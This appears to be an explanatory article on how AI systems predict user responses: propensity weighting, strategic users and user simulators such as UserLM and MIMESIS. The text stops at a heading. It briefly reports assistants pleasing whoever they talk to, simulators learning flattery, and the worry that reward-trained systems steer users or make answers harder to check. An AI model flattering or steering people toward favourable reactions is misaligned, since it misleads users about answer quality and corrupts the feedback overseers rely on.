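# How AI systems learn to predict their users' responses, and whether they steer them

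## What it means to predict a user's response

Search engines rank advertisements partly by the chance that a given person will click, news sites can pick their lead story in much the same way, and the companies behind chatbots and coding assistants can record which answers people accepted, edited or ignored. All of these systems adapt to their users by predicting what a person will do when shown a particular thing. Researchers in software help, advertising, recommendation and conversational AI have worked on that prediction since at least the early 1990s, often under different names. Their work has also raised the worry that a system rewarded for favorable reactions may come to steer people toward giving them.

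A few terms need fixed meanings. An *output* is anything the system shows the user: an answer, a recommendation, a code edit or a question. The *response* is what the user then does, such as accepting, editing, ignoring, replying or leaving. The *context* is what the system knows when it chooses the output, for instance the request and the earlier conversation. A *user response model* gives the probability of each response, given the context and a possible output:

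P(response | context, output)

The vertical bar means "given". For one context and one output, the model might assign a probability of 0.6 to acceptance, 0.3 to an edit and 0.1 to no reaction. The probabilities of all possible responses add up to 1. The output is to the right of the bar because the system controls it. Anyone who has the model can therefore try different candidate outputs and compare the predictions.

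Žliobaitė and Pechenizkiy (2013), in *Predictive User Modeling with Actionable Attributes*, gave nearly the same formula for direct marketing, with a toy example to show why it should include the output. A marketer mails an offer to ten men and ten women, choosing blue or yellow envelopes at random. Three people sign up from each color, so color makes no difference overall, but it does within each sex. Women sign up at a rate of 0.6 for blue and 0.2 for yellow, and men at zero for blue and 0.4 for yellow. Sending women blue envelopes and men yellow ones would raise the expected rate from 0.3 to 0.5. The choice of envelope matters only for people whose decision it can change, since some would sign up with either color and others with neither.

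An invented example, with numbers that describe no real product, has the same shape. An assistant answers questions about software and can give a short answer or a long one. Half of its users are experts and half are novices, and the assistant cannot tell at the outset which is which. These are the probabilities that a user accepts the answer:

| | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.8 | 0.6 |
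| Novice | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Average over all users | 0.55 | 0.55 |

The two answers do equally well on average, so an assistant with no information about the user has no basis for choosing between them. If it had information about the user's expertise, it could give experts the short answer and novices the long one, and users would accept the answer 65 percent of the time.

### The interaction loop

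Prediction is one part of a cycle. *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2010) describes this cycle on Yahoo's front page. On each visit, the algorithm observes information about the visitor and the available articles, then picks an article based on earlier visitors' clicks. It records a payoff of 1 for a click or 0 for none and revises its estimates before the next visit.

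In the invented example, one turn of the loop might begin with a user asking how to merge two files, which is the context. The assistant shows a short answer, and the user accepts it. The system stores the context, the answer and the acceptance as a row in its *interaction log*. Before choosing its next answer, it can revise both its estimate of how often people in general accept short answers to such requests and its estimate of how likely this particular user is to be an expert.

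The row contains nothing about the long answer, because nobody saw it. Because of this gap, which Li and colleagues stress, such systems occasionally show something other than the option with the highest predicted response, for example a random article on a small fraction of visits. Li and colleagues measured only clicks. By replaying more than 33 million recorded events, they estimated that their algorithm would get 12.5 percent more clicks than a standard one that ignored who the visitor was.

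### Policies, rewards and Bayes' rule

A system's *policy* is the rule it uses to choose its outputs. "Always give the short answer" is a policy, and so is "give the short answer nine times in ten". A user response model supplies probabilities, and the policy determines how to use them. The obvious use is to show the output with the highest predicted acceptance, but there are several others.

Developers usually build the model by *supervised training*. They collect past cases with known outcomes, here the rows of the interaction log, and a program gradually adjusts the model's internal numbers until the model gives high probability to the responses users made. The log contains the correct answer to each of these predictions, but nobody has marked which output the system should have shown.

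*Reinforcement learning* changes the policy directly. The system tries outputs, receives a number for each result (the *reward*), and shifts toward the outputs that earned more. Developers can train for the total reward over a whole conversation, so an output that earns little at first can still become more likely if it leads to higher rewards later. The reward may be a raw click, or it may come from a *reward model*, which learns to score outputs. A reward model that scores an answer by the predicted chance that the user will give it a thumbs-up is a user response model, whereas one that predicts a paid rater's verdict is a model of the rater.

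*Bayes' rule* is the standard way to revise a belief in the light of evidence. For a user who has just accepted a short answer, it reads:

P(expert | accepts) = P(accepts | expert) × P(expert) / P(accepts)

The probability that the user is an expert, given their response, equals the probability before the response, multiplied by how often experts respond this way and divided by how often users in general do. Experts accept short answers with probability 0.8 and novices with probability 0.3, so an acceptance makes it more probable that the user is an expert, and a refusal makes it less probable. A response that both groups gave equally often would leave the probability unchanged.

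### From Lumière to chatbots

Microsoft Research started the Lumière project in 1993 to infer what users of office software needed from their mouse and keyboard actions. *The Lumière Project* (Horvitz, Breese and colleagues, 2013; first presented in 1998) describes a prototype for the Excel spreadsheet program. The prototype was built around a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables in which each link carries probabilities. A user who would welcome help is more likely to pause, and more likely to have just searched through several menus. Distracted users pause too, so a pause alone is weak evidence. The prototype used such signs to compute probabilities for about 40 kinds of problem, and the probability that the user would like help at that moment. When the probability that the user would like help passed a threshold the user had set, a small window opened. It closed with an apology if the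 user ignored it.

That last probability is close to a user response model in which the help window is the output. However, experts estimated its numbers, and the group still listed learning them from logs as ongoing work. The commercial product used only part of the idea. Horvitz recalls in *Lumiere Project* that the Office Assistant in Office '97 applied Bayesian inference only when users asked for help, while a fairly simple set of rules decided when the animated character offered tips. His group had worried that this would distract people. Because the probabilistic method never controlled the interruptions, the Assistant's later reputation for interrupting is poor evidence against it.

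Web advertising supplied the data that Lumière lacked. *User-click Modelling for Predicting Purchase Intent* (2021) credits Richardson and colleagues, in 2007, with a logistic model of clicks on search advertisements. The model adds up weighted features of the query, the advertisement and its position, then turns the sum into a probability. Because it works on features, it can give an estimate for an advertisement that nobody has seen yet. The Bayesian approach also carried over from Lumière, and the survey *User Response Prediction in Online Advertising* (2021) lists a Bayesian click predictor built for Microsoft's own search engine, Bing. Click predictors predict the action itself and need not represent the hidden need that Lumière tried to infer from users' actions.

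A chatbot composes text that may never have existed before, rather than picking from a stock of advertisements as a search engine does, so developers need a scorer that works on any text. Li, Kiseleva and colleagues (2020), in *Optimizing Interactive Systems via Data-Driven Objectives*, report that earlier work on dialogue mostly relied on rewards that designers wrote by hand, such as a measure of coherence. They cite Christiano and colleagues (2017) and Leike and colleagues (2018) for the alternative of learning the reward from people's feedback. Their own method, which they tested on two simulated systems, infers a reward from logs that contain no ratings. The method depends on the assumption that people keep using a system because it is at least partly fulfilling their goals.

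### Doing, liking, endorsing and benefiting

That assumption is convenient and often true. It also runs together four things that can come apart:

1. what the user will do;
2. what the user likes, meaning how the output feels at the time;
3. what the user would endorse on reflection, with the relevant facts and time to think;
4. what is good for the user, whether or not the user ever agrees.

The formula P(response | context, output) describes only what the user will do. In the invented example, an expert accepts a short answer with probability 0.8, and that probability would be the same if half of the short answers were wrong.

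Philosophers have made similar distinctions. Gabriel's *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) considers several possible aims for an AI system, including satisfying the preferences a person's behavior reveals, satisfying the preferences the person would have if rational and informed, and promoting the person's well-being. Each has problems. Behavior is easy to observe, but people choose things that harm them, through ignorance or addiction, and people with few opportunities learn to want less. Many different sets of preferences could also produce the same behavior. Somebody has to correct the observed preferences to infer informed ones, and a fully informed person may still want something self-destructive. Most people agree that well-being includes health, security and social relationships, but no log records it directly. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues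 that preferences are useful evidence of a person's values but should not be the target themselves.

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models one mechanism that can make people's behavior differ from what they would endorse. It compares an online platform to a party host who refills a guest's empty bowl of potato chips, when the guest may be hoping that somebody will take the bowl away. In the mathematical model, every user has two selves. After each post or video, the impulsive self moves straight on to the next with probability p; otherwise the thoughtful self decides whether to stay. Once the thoughtful self has had enough and gains nothing more from the session, the user still consumes an average of p/(1 − p) further items before leaving, which is four items if p is 0.8 and nine if p is 0.9. These extra items make the session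 longer and leave the user worse off. The platform in the model aims only at the user's welfare, but it still goes wrong because its designers read long sessions as a sign of happy users. The model is theoretical, so it doesn't measure the size of this gap on any real platform. It also doesn't imply that engagement is always bad, since guests may want the host to refill a bowl of salad.

Suppose a user asks the assistant for a spreadsheet formula, gets a wrong one, and accepts it rather than spend ten tedious minutes checking it. A model that had predicted acceptance would be right. The user probably liked the answer too, since the chore is over. Whether the user would endorse accepting it on reflection depends on what they reflect on. They would reject this formula if told of the error, but they might still defend their habit of leaving small things unchecked. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution*,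 which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, treats reliance as acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection, and gives the example of someone who wants a piece of code and doesn't want to learn to write it. Whether the acceptance was good for the user depends on what the spreadsheet is for. A wrong total does little harm in a party budget but may do a good deal in a tax return.

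People may have good reason to accept an AI system's answers without checking them. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) proposes that people weigh the effort of engaging with a task against the benefit of getting it right, and rely too heavily on an AI system when engaging does not seem worth it. If so, an acceptance rate depends on how hard answers are to check as well as how good they are, and a developer could raise it by making answers harder to check.

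Experiments suggest that the problem is substantial. In *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) studied people who could consult a chatbot while reasoning. They use the term "cognitive surrender" for uncritically adopting the chatbot's answers instead of thinking for oneself. According to Shaw's figures in PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, participants in the first study who opened the chat followed correct advice over 90 percent of the time and incorrect advice about 80 percent of the time. By Bayes' rule, such a person's acceptance of an answer raises the odds that it was correct by a factor of little more than 9/8, so it is almost no evidence of correctness.

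Tedium may not be the main reason. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* describes another experiment, in which access to a chatbot that was usually wrong cut accuracy from 27 to 9 percent. Paying participants raised it only to 16 percent. If people had merely been saving effort, payment would probably have helped more, unless the sums were too small to matter.

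Lumière's designers had met a version of this problem before they built their models. They had human experts in a separate room watch people work in Excel and send them typed advice, which the subjects thought came from an experimental help system. When the experts misjudged a subject's goal, the subject often began to try out the features the advice described. The experts took this to mean that they had guessed correctly, and sent more advice of the same kind. With practice they became more cautious and learned to begin with "if you are trying to do x". A program that counted advice as successful whenever people followed it would have recorded those wrong guesses as correct.

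## What a log of past interactions can teach

An interaction log lacks responses to outputs that users never saw, and it also reflects the old system's choices about which users saw which outputs. If the system made those choices with any skill, a plain comparison of how often users accepted each output can be badly wrong.

Suppose an earlier version of the invented software assistant knew from a sign-up form which users were experts. It served 500 experts and 500 novices, and gave short answers to 90 percent of the experts and 20 percent of the novices. With the acceptance probabilities from before, its log would on average look like this:

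| | Saw short | Accepted | Saw long | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 450 | 360 | 50 | 30 |
| Novices | 100 | 30 | 400 | 200 |
| All users | 550 | 390 (71%) | 450 | 230 (51%) |

In the log, the acceptance rate is 20 percentage points higher for short answers, but either kind of answer would be accepted 55 percent of the time if everyone received it. The short answers went mostly to experts, who accept more answers of both kinds. Statisticians call this confounding, because expertise influenced both which answer a user saw and how the user responded. If developers trusted the raw rates and gave everyone short answers, acceptance would fall from 62 percent under the old policy (620 of 1,000 users) to 55 percent.

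### Correcting for who saw what

Developers who still had the sign-up forms could compare experts with experts and novices with novices. Real contexts are usually too varied for that, because hardly any two users share the same request and history. A more general correction requires one extra number in each row, the *propensity*, which is the probability that the logging system would choose the output it showed. The propensity of a short answer is 0.9 for an expert and 0.2 for a novice.

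*Inverse propensity weighting* divides each response by its propensity. A novice had only a one in five chance of seeing a short answer, so each novice who did see one counts five times. For an output a, the estimate is:

estimated acceptance of a = (1/n) × Σ rᵢ / pᵢ, summed over the rows that showed a

Here r is 1 for an acceptance and 0 otherwise, p is the propensity, and n is the number of all rows, including those that showed something else. To see why this works, take one user who would accept a with probability q. The system shows them a with probability p, and if they then accept, their row contributes 1/p. In every other case it contributes nothing. The expected contribution is p × q × 1/p, which is q. The old system's preference for one output over another cancels out, and the average over all users is the acceptance rate that a would have had if everyone had seen it. In the example:

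short: (360/0.9 + 30/0.2) / 1000 = (400 + 150) / 1000 = 0.55

long: (30/0.1 + 200/0.8) / 1000 = (300 + 250) / 1000 = 0.55

The same method can evaluate a policy that nobody has tried. For the policy "short answers for experts, long ones for novices", the developers keep only the rows where the logged answer has the length the policy would choose, and get (360/0.9 + 200/0.8) / 1000 = 0.65. *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning* (2011) credits the method to a 1952 paper by Horvitz and Thompson.

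### Where the weights go wrong

If the old system had never given an expert a long answer, the first term for long answers would vanish and the estimate would be 0.25. The developers could not tell from the calculation that it left out half of their users.

Small but nonzero propensities make the estimate noisy. Only 50 experts saw a long answer, and each acceptance among them counts ten times, so five more acceptances would move the estimate from 0.55 to 0.60. Its standard error, the typical size of such chance variation, is about 5.5 points, nearly twice the figure for short answers. A common remedy is to cap the weights, which makes the estimate steadier but biased. With a cap of 5, the estimate for long answers would drop to 0.40.

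Many systems never stored propensities. Developers can try to estimate them from the log, but they need to know what the old system based its choices on. Someone who had lost the sign-up forms would see that 45 percent of users got long answers and use 0.45 for everyone. The estimate would then be (230/0.45)/1,000, or 0.51, the same as the raw rate.

*Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) studies a deployed health coach built on a large language model (LLM). The researchers had to reconstruct the coach's propensities, and they warn that their moderately accurate reconstruction could bias the results. They capped the weights and added other corrections. They estimated that heavy use of the coach's software tools earned the highest average reward but harmed users with low literacy and high self-efficacy (confidence in their own ability to act).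 Better propensities would not have exposed that harm, because even a correct average can hide harm to a subgroup.

A new chatbot model will almost never repeat a 200-word answer from the log, because the probability of writing any particular one is minute. Most of its outputs are therefore untried. Recommender systems have a milder form of this problem. Bai, Guan and Wang, in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Training for Online Recommendation*, note that reweighting methods need a great deal of data and work badly when there are many possible outputs. They instead train a model of the user on the log and use it to train the policy. This replaces the noise from reweighting with any errors in the user model.

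### Combining the weights with a model

The *doubly robust estimator* uses a user response model and the weights together. It starts with the model's prediction for every user. It then looks at the rows where users really saw the output, measures how far the model was off, and adds a weighted correction:

estimate for a = (1/n) × [ Σ m(xᵢ, a) over all rows + Σ (rᵢ − m(xᵢ, a)) / pᵢ over the rows that showed a ]

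The term m(x, a) is the predicted probability that a user in context x accepts a. Suppose the model predicts that experts accept long answers with probability 0.5, when the true probability is 0.6, and is right about novices. The model alone gives an estimate of 0.50. For the 50 experts who saw long answers, it predicts 25 acceptances, but the log records 30. Dividing the five extra acceptances by 0.1 gives 50, which adds 0.05 to the estimate and brings it to the correct 0.55.

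If the model is right but the propensities are wrong, the log still contains, on average, as many acceptances as the model predicts, so the wrong weights multiply a difference that averages zero. The estimate is called doubly robust because it is unbiased if either the model or the propensities are correct. *Doubly-Robust Off-Policy Evaluation with Estimated Logging Policy* (2024) proves a similar guarantee for logs without recorded propensities, which developers have to estimate. The doubly robust estimate still converges on the truth as data accumulate, provided that either the propensity model or the response model has the right form.

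In practice, the model and the propensities will both be somewhat wrong. If the model predicts 0.5 for those experts and the developers believe the propensity was 0.2 instead of 0.1, the doubly robust estimate is 0.525. The model alone would give 0.50 and the weights alone 0.40. The two errors multiply, so the method does well when both are small. It does not correct for a cause that is missing from both the model and the propensities. If the developers had lost the sign-up forms, they would have to leave expertise out of both and would get 0.51 again.

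### Paying for some randomness

The surest remedy is to have the policy choose some answers at random and record the probability of each choice. If the assistant matches its answers to users' expertise but picks one at random for one user in ten, acceptance falls from 65 to 64 percent, because users accept random answers 55 percent of the time. Every answer then has a known propensity of at least 0.05 for every kind of user, and the developers are much less likely to make the seven-point mistake of giving everyone short answers.

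Bai and colleagues point out that poor exploratory recommendations can drive users away, and a random answer to a medical question could do more harm. Companies therefore keep their experiments small, so it matters how much they can learn from a small one.

Jin and Syrgkanis (2026), in *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, study this problem for services where users choose among several language models. A reader who likes concise prose may pick a model known for it and also rate it more generously, so the ratings of different models come from different kinds of people. Jin and Syrgkanis combine a small experiment, which assigns models at random, with reruns of every candidate model on stored prompts. The experiment shows how users score a given output in a given context, and the reruns show which outputs each model tends to produce. A model's value in a context is its average score over those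 outputs. They prove that, under their assumptions, these two sources are enough to compare the models, though adding the large log of ordinary use can make the estimate more precise.

In tests on summarization and coding, no single way of using the large log was always best. The proof also covers only single exchanges, where the output depends on the stored context and nothing else about the user. It fails for long adaptive conversations, where users keep influencing what the model writes next. The experiment must also have covered the kinds of output that the reruns produce.

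### What a response signifies

Randomization determines which answer each user sees, but someone still has to decide which user responses count as acceptance. The most common response to a chatbot's answer is probably silence, which is hard to interpret. One user copies the answer and leaves satisfied, another gives up, and a third is interrupted, but the log may record all three in the same way.

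Thumbs and emoji are easier to interpret but rare, and the people who leave them are not a random sample. Suppose 800 of 1,000 users are satisfied, and 2 percent of satisfied users and 10 percent of dissatisfied ones leave a reaction (invented numbers again). The log would contain 16 positive reactions and 20 negative ones, so a service that satisfied 80 percent of its users would have an approval rate of 44 percent. This is the selection problem again, except that users do the selecting, and no system can record the probability that a person will react.

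Edits and follow-up messages are more plentiful. Gao (2024) observes in *Learning from Naturally Occurring Human Feedback*, a talk on writing assistants, that users often revise a draft before using it, so ordinary use produces feedback without extra work. In Gao's example, an assistant summarizes an article about farming in a paragraph, and the user turns the paragraph into short bullet points. The edit suggests that the user wanted something different, but it doesn't show whether they want bullet points always, only in summaries, or only today because they are making slides. Gao's framework infers a preference from past edits in similar contexts and aims to reduce the total amount of editing. However, a low amount of editing doesn't distinguish users who like the drafts from users who have stopped bothering to fix them.

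A dissatisfied follow-up such as "no, shorter" is more explicit, but many follow-ups only continue the task. Meta and Cursor, the maker of an AI code editor, have both trained on these kinds of signals.

*UPSHIFT* (Wang, Lizhanhao and colleagues, 2026) tries to separate a user's lasting preferences from the details of each task. It assumes that when people ask for a change, they are on average trying to get an answer they will like better. Any one request may concern only the task at hand, but what recurs over many conversations probably reflects the person. For each past conversation, the method records the language model's internal state (a long list of numbers) as the model writes its first answer and again as it writes an answer after the user has asked for changes, and subtracts one from the other. The average of these differences over all of a user's conversations is a direction in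 the model's internal space, which represents the user's preferences without putting them into words. When the same user asks something new, the method adds a small multiple of that direction to the model's state as it writes. This requires neither retraining the model nor giving it the old conversations.

To test it, Wang and colleagues had a language model play 40 users based on public LinkedIn profiles. Each simulated user held 60 conversations with an assistant that could not see the profile. Another language model that could see the profile then compared answers on ten new topics. With the smaller of two assistants, the adjusted answers in the best setting reached an Elo rating of 1605 (a score computed from pairwise contests, as in chess), against 1364 for unadjusted ones. By the usual Elo formula, that gap means winning about four contests in five. The larger assistant gained about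 as much.

It is less clear how much of this gain comes from learning individual taste. In a check on five users, a user's own direction beat directions taken from other users by 32 to 72 points on the smaller assistant and 37 to 105 on the larger. These gaps are much smaller than the overall gain of about 240 points, though ratings from different contests are not strictly comparable. Plausibly, most of the simulated users wanted similar improvements, and the method learned those along with individual taste. No humans took part, and the requests a model generates from a profile may be more consistent than a person's. Wang and colleagues also caution that users may prefer flattery or unwarranted confidence, which a method like this would learn as readily as a taste for short answers.

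### Users who respond in order to train the system

Many users know or suspect that the system learns from their responses, and some choose their responses to teach it something, not just to react to an output.

*Human Strategic Steering Improves Performance of Interactive Optimization* (Colella, Daee and colleagues, 2020) describes a laboratory experiment in which people influenced a program through their answers. The program had to find the highest point of a hidden curve by asking for its height at one place after another. The 21 participants could see the curve and could give any height they liked, and many exaggerated to send the program toward the peak. The program scored higher and improved faster with their answers than with true ones. The participants were mostly technically trained and could see a display of the program's current estimates; in a small pilot without that display,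 people were much worse at guiding it. The false answers helped because the participants and the program had the same goal, but anyone who took the recorded answers as true would still get an inaccurate picture of the curve.

People do something similar with recommendations. For *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) built a music player and had 750 people use it. They told half of them to expect personal recommendations at the end, and gave each participant one of three descriptions of how the algorithm learned. The descriptions did not affect which songs the player chose. Participants who heard that the algorithm mainly watched likes and dislikes used those buttons 1.9 times as often as those who heard that it mainly watched listening time. Some may have pressed the buttons just to please the researchers, but it is hard to explain by that alone why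 people who expected personal recommendations also behaved differently from those who did not. In a survey afterward, nearly half said they adapted their behavior on real platforms. Some ignored songs they liked for fear of getting too many similar ones, and some kept separate accounts for different moods.

*User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms* (Cen, Ilyas and Mądry, 2023), an earlier theoretical paper, analyzes how such behavior affects the platform. In its model, a platform commits to an algorithm and updates its beliefs about a user by Bayes' rule, and the user, who knows the algorithm, decides how to respond. A *naive* user does whatever benefits them most at each step, while a *strategic* user also considers what the platform will show later.

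Suppose a film service assumes that every user clicks only on horror, only on comedy, or on anything. One user enjoys four in five horror films and one in five comedies. If she clicks on every film she likes, her first click on a comedy rules out the horror-only type. The service concludes that she likes anything and shows her half of each, and she enjoys half of what she sees. If she instead ignores the comedies she would have liked, the service shows her 99 percent horror. She then enjoys about 80 percent of what she sees and clicks more, which also benefits the service.

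The harm comes when the service considers changing its algorithm. Suppose it plans to show fewer of the films it classes as toxic, which include much of the horror that a strategic user has been clicking on. The log contains no clicks on comedies, so the service predicts that the change will reduce clicks. But under the new algorithm, the user might start clicking on comedies, and total clicks could rise. Cen and colleagues prove that there are cases where the service predicts fewer clicks but would get more. They don't estimate how common such cases are.

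Teaching a system also takes patience, and people differ in how much they have. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, reverses the order of play in what economists call a Stackelberg game, where one side commits first and the other responds. Here the users commit to a way of engaging, and an algorithm that wants long engagement responds. Shirali's example is someone who wants calm music for work but is also a fan of a singer whose songs are distracting and hold their attention longer. Refusing the singer's songs teaches the algorithm, at the cost of some enjoyment now. If other users' tastes have made the singer the firm default, refusing is worthwhile only when

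number of future songs the user takes into account > r(calm) / (r(calm) − r(singer))

where r is the value of a song to the user. If a calm song is worth 1 and one of the singer's 0.8, the user must look more than five songs ahead. At 0.95 the threshold is twenty. Someone less patient listens to the singer all day, and leaves a log that looks like devotion. A "not interested" button lowers the threshold even if pressing it is a small nuisance. If pressing it costs 0.1 and the singer's songs hold attention twice as long as calm ones, the threshold in the 0.8 case falls from 5 to 3.5. These figures come from a model in which the algorithm knows how each type of user behaves, so they illustrate the mechanism and don't predict how real listeners behave.

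If users behave in these ways, P(response | context, output) is incomplete, because the response also depends on the policy, or on what the user believes the policy to be. A model trained under one policy may therefore predict badly under another, even if users' tastes have not changed.

Inverse propensity weighting does not solve this. Suppose experts accept only 20 of the 50 long answers they see, instead of 30, because they worry that accepting one will bring them more. The estimate for long answers becomes (20/0.1 + 200/0.8) / 1000, or 0.45. If the assistant announced that everyone would get long answers from now on, the experts would have no reason to hold back, and the true rate would be 0.55. The propensities are exact, but they correct only for who saw the long answers. A randomized experiment has the same flaw if its participants think their reactions will influence what they see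 next. Cen, Ilyas and Mądry expect that if a platform turned to a signal people don't think to control, such as how fast they scroll, users would find out and change how they scroll.

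## Neural networks that predict or imitate the user

A chatbot's answers are almost always new text, so a user response model for a chatbot has to generalize from the answers in the log to answers that aren't in it. Developers usually start with a language model, which has already learned a lot about what text means, and adapt it in one of two ways. A *reaction classifier* estimates the probability of one particular response, such as a thumbs-up. A *user simulator* writes the user's whole next message.

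### Predicting a single reaction

In a reaction classifier, the language model reads the context and a possible output and turns them into a long list of numbers, h. A small added layer multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results to get a score s, and converts the score into a probability between 0 and 1:

s = w · h + b

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

Training adjusts the weights, and often the language model as well, to reduce the *cross-entropy loss* over the n rows of the log:

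L = −(1/n) Σ [ yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ) ]

Here y is 1 if the user gave the reaction and 0 if not. If the model predicted 0.9 and the reaction came, that row adds 0.11 to the sum. If the model predicted 0.1 and the reaction came, it adds 2.30. Confident mistakes therefore add a lot to the sum, but needlessly cautious predictions also increase it. When 30 percent of users in the same situation react, the average loss is lowest at p = 0.3, so with enough data, training moves the predictions toward the true frequencies. Meta's P[Love], which predicts "love" reactions to a chatbot's answers, is a classifier of this general kind.

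Because such reactions are rare, developers often keep every positive example and throw away most of the negative ones, which saves computing but makes the reaction look more common than it is. Suppose that 1 example in 10 is positive in training and only 1 in 1,000 in use. The correction is easiest in terms of odds, p/(1 − p), because Bayes' rule then becomes a multiplication:

odds after reading the text = odds before × likelihood ratio

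The likelihood ratio is how much more often such text occurs among positive examples than among negative ones. Throwing away negatives at random changes the odds before reading, but leaves this ratio alone. In training the odds before are 1/9. A score of 0.5 means odds of 1 after reading, so the ratio must be 9. In use the odds before are 1/999:

odds = 9 × 1/999 = 1/111

p = 1/112 ≈ 0.9%

The correction divides every score's odds by 111 (or subtracts 4.7 from s), so even a score of 0.99 becomes 47 percent. This doesn't change the order of the outputs, so a developer who only wants the highest-scoring one can skip it. The correction matters when the developer has to weigh the probability against something else, such as the chance of annoying the user. The factor of 111 holds only if the positive examples in use resemble those in training, which they may not if the service moves the reaction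 button or attracts different users.

### Writing the user's next message

Developers who want to train or test an assistant over many turns need a model that can write the user's side of a conversation, which a classifier cannot do. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) trained such a model, UserLM, on about 344,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, after removing near-duplicates. UserLM learns to produce each of the user's messages from what came before it. It also learns when users leave, because a special marker follows the assistant's last answer in each training conversation. GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, wrote a short statement of the user's goal for each conversation, and researchers can supply a new goal to make UserLM simulate a user with a particular task.

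The loss is cross-entropy again, applied to each word (strictly, each word or piece of a word) of the user's messages:

L = −(1/N) Σ log P(word i | goal, conversation so far)

Researchers usually report e^L, the *perplexity*. A perplexity of 7 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among seven equally likely words. On a separate collection of conversations, the larger UserLM had a perplexity of 7.4, compared with 20.8 for the best of the assistant models instructed to play a user.

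Naous and colleagues also devised six tests of behavior:

| | GPT-4o playing a user | UserLM (larger) | Real users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variety of words in opening messages | 74% | 95% | 94% |
| Overlap with the wording of the goal | 7.7% | 2.7% | 1.7% |
| Ending when the real user did (F1, out of 100) | 1 | 64 | – |
| Human-written, according to an AI-text detector | 3% | 80% | 90% |
| Keeping to the user's role | 39% | 94% | – |
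| Keeping to the user's goal | 71% | 95% | – |

(F1 combines the share of real endings that the model caught with the share of its own endings that were right.)

GPT-4o played the user badly, even with instructions to spread its request over several turns, keep its messages short and make an occasional typo. It still behaved like the assistant it was trained to be. In the test of roles, the simulated user asks a multiple-choice question, and the assistant says it is unsure and asks the user for the answer. Someone who had to ask would not normally know, but GPT-4o gave an answer about 61 percent of the time. In the test of goals, the assistant proposes a different topic, and GPT-4o often went along. Naous and colleagues tentatively connect this with assistants' tendency to please whoever they are talking to. GPT-4o is a more capable assistant than its smaller version, but it did better on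 only two of the six tests. UserLM did better when trained from a base model, which has only learned to continue text, than from a model already trained as an assistant.

An assistant's measured performance depends on which model simulates the user. A GPT-4o assistant scored 74.6 percent on a set of math and coding tasks when GPT-4o also played the user, and 57.4 percent when UserLM did. No real users attempted these tasks, so the lower score isn't necessarily more accurate. UserLM also tended to add requirements, such as that a program avoid certain built-in functions, which may have caused some of the drop by making the tasks harder.

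*MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) compares real and simulated users in τ-bench, a test in which an agent uses software tools on a user's behalf. The same agent, built on GPT-5.5, was used throughout. It succeeded in 63.6 percent of its conversations with real users, but in 82.4 to 84.4 percent when one of three leading commercial models played the user. Testing only with those models would therefore overestimate the agent's success rate on these tasks by about 20 points. When two small models without any special training played the user, the success rate was about 15 points lower than with real users. With models trained to simulate users, it was always within 10.3 points of the rate with real users.

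### Adding what users leave unsaid

A user's message may reveal little about what they thought of the previous answer. In *ThoughtTrace* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026), 1,058 people used a chatbot for tasks they chose and wrote private notes on why they sent each message and what they thought of each answer. One participant asked for help preparing for a trip and got a standard checklist. Their notes show that they were an anxious, inexperienced traveler, found the list generic, and were annoyed that it ignored the conference they were going to, but their next message only asked for a structured breakdown.

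A model that predicted users' behavior performed 41.7 percent better, in relative terms, when it was given such notes. A deployed system doesn't have them, and Jin and colleagues found that leading language models were poor at guessing their contents. The gain is therefore better evidence of how much ordinary logs leave out than of how much a deployed predictor could improve. People may also chat differently when they have to explain themselves as they go.

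Two groups have since trained simulators to generate the missing thoughts. Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026), in *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, have the simulator write a hidden evaluation z of the assistant's answer before it writes the user's message u. With c for the conversation so far, the model is:

P(z, u | c) = P(z | c) × P(u | z, c)

The evaluation contains a private thought, a rating from 1 to 5, a verdict on whether the assistant followed instructions, a label (critique, praise or neutral) and, unless the label is neutral, a few words of feedback. In the paper's example, a user who wants a browser extension thinks "misunderstood my setup" but only types "try something different". Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro generated all 238,636 evaluations from WildChat conversations, so the simulator learns Gemini's guesses about what users thought rather than thoughts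 the users reported.

The simulator predicted the user's words slightly better when it wrote an evaluation first. For the middle-sized of three models, perplexity fell from 3.33 to 3.13. Evaluations did not help the simulator complain at the right moments. The same model's F1 score on this measure was 73.0 with evaluations and 74.4 without. At the largest size, a model that was only instructed to play a user scored higher on this measure than the one trained with evaluations (72.4 against 69.9). The main benefit of the evaluations is that each simulated message comes with a rating.

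MIMESIS, which Phan and colleagues developed mostly at Meta, learned from the notes people wrote for *ThoughtTrace*. The model first learned to predict the next human message in 21.2 million examples from 62 collections. It then trained on the 2,155 *ThoughtTrace* conversations, writing the person's reported reasons as a private thought before each public message. Finally, reinforcement learning rewarded it for doing well on 24 tasks. One task was to act out 13 kinds of awkward behavior that GPT-5.6 had identified in the *ThoughtTrace* conversations, such as judging an answer by a standard the user never mentioned, adding requirements late, or refusing to answer a clarifying question. The reward depended on whether the behavior occurred, came at the right time, seemed natural and fitted the facts of the case. The reward fell by half if the model described the behavior instead of acting it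 out.

The larger MIMESIS model scored 94.0 on a benchmark of how closely simulated conversations match real ones, against 80.6 for Claude Opus 5, the best of its rivals. Most of its advantage was in pacing and in how it revealed information over several turns. It also narrowly led on a broader index of simulation ability, 65.7 to 64.9. That result is weaker evidence because the model's reinforcement learning used tasks from the same suite.

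### How to test a predictor

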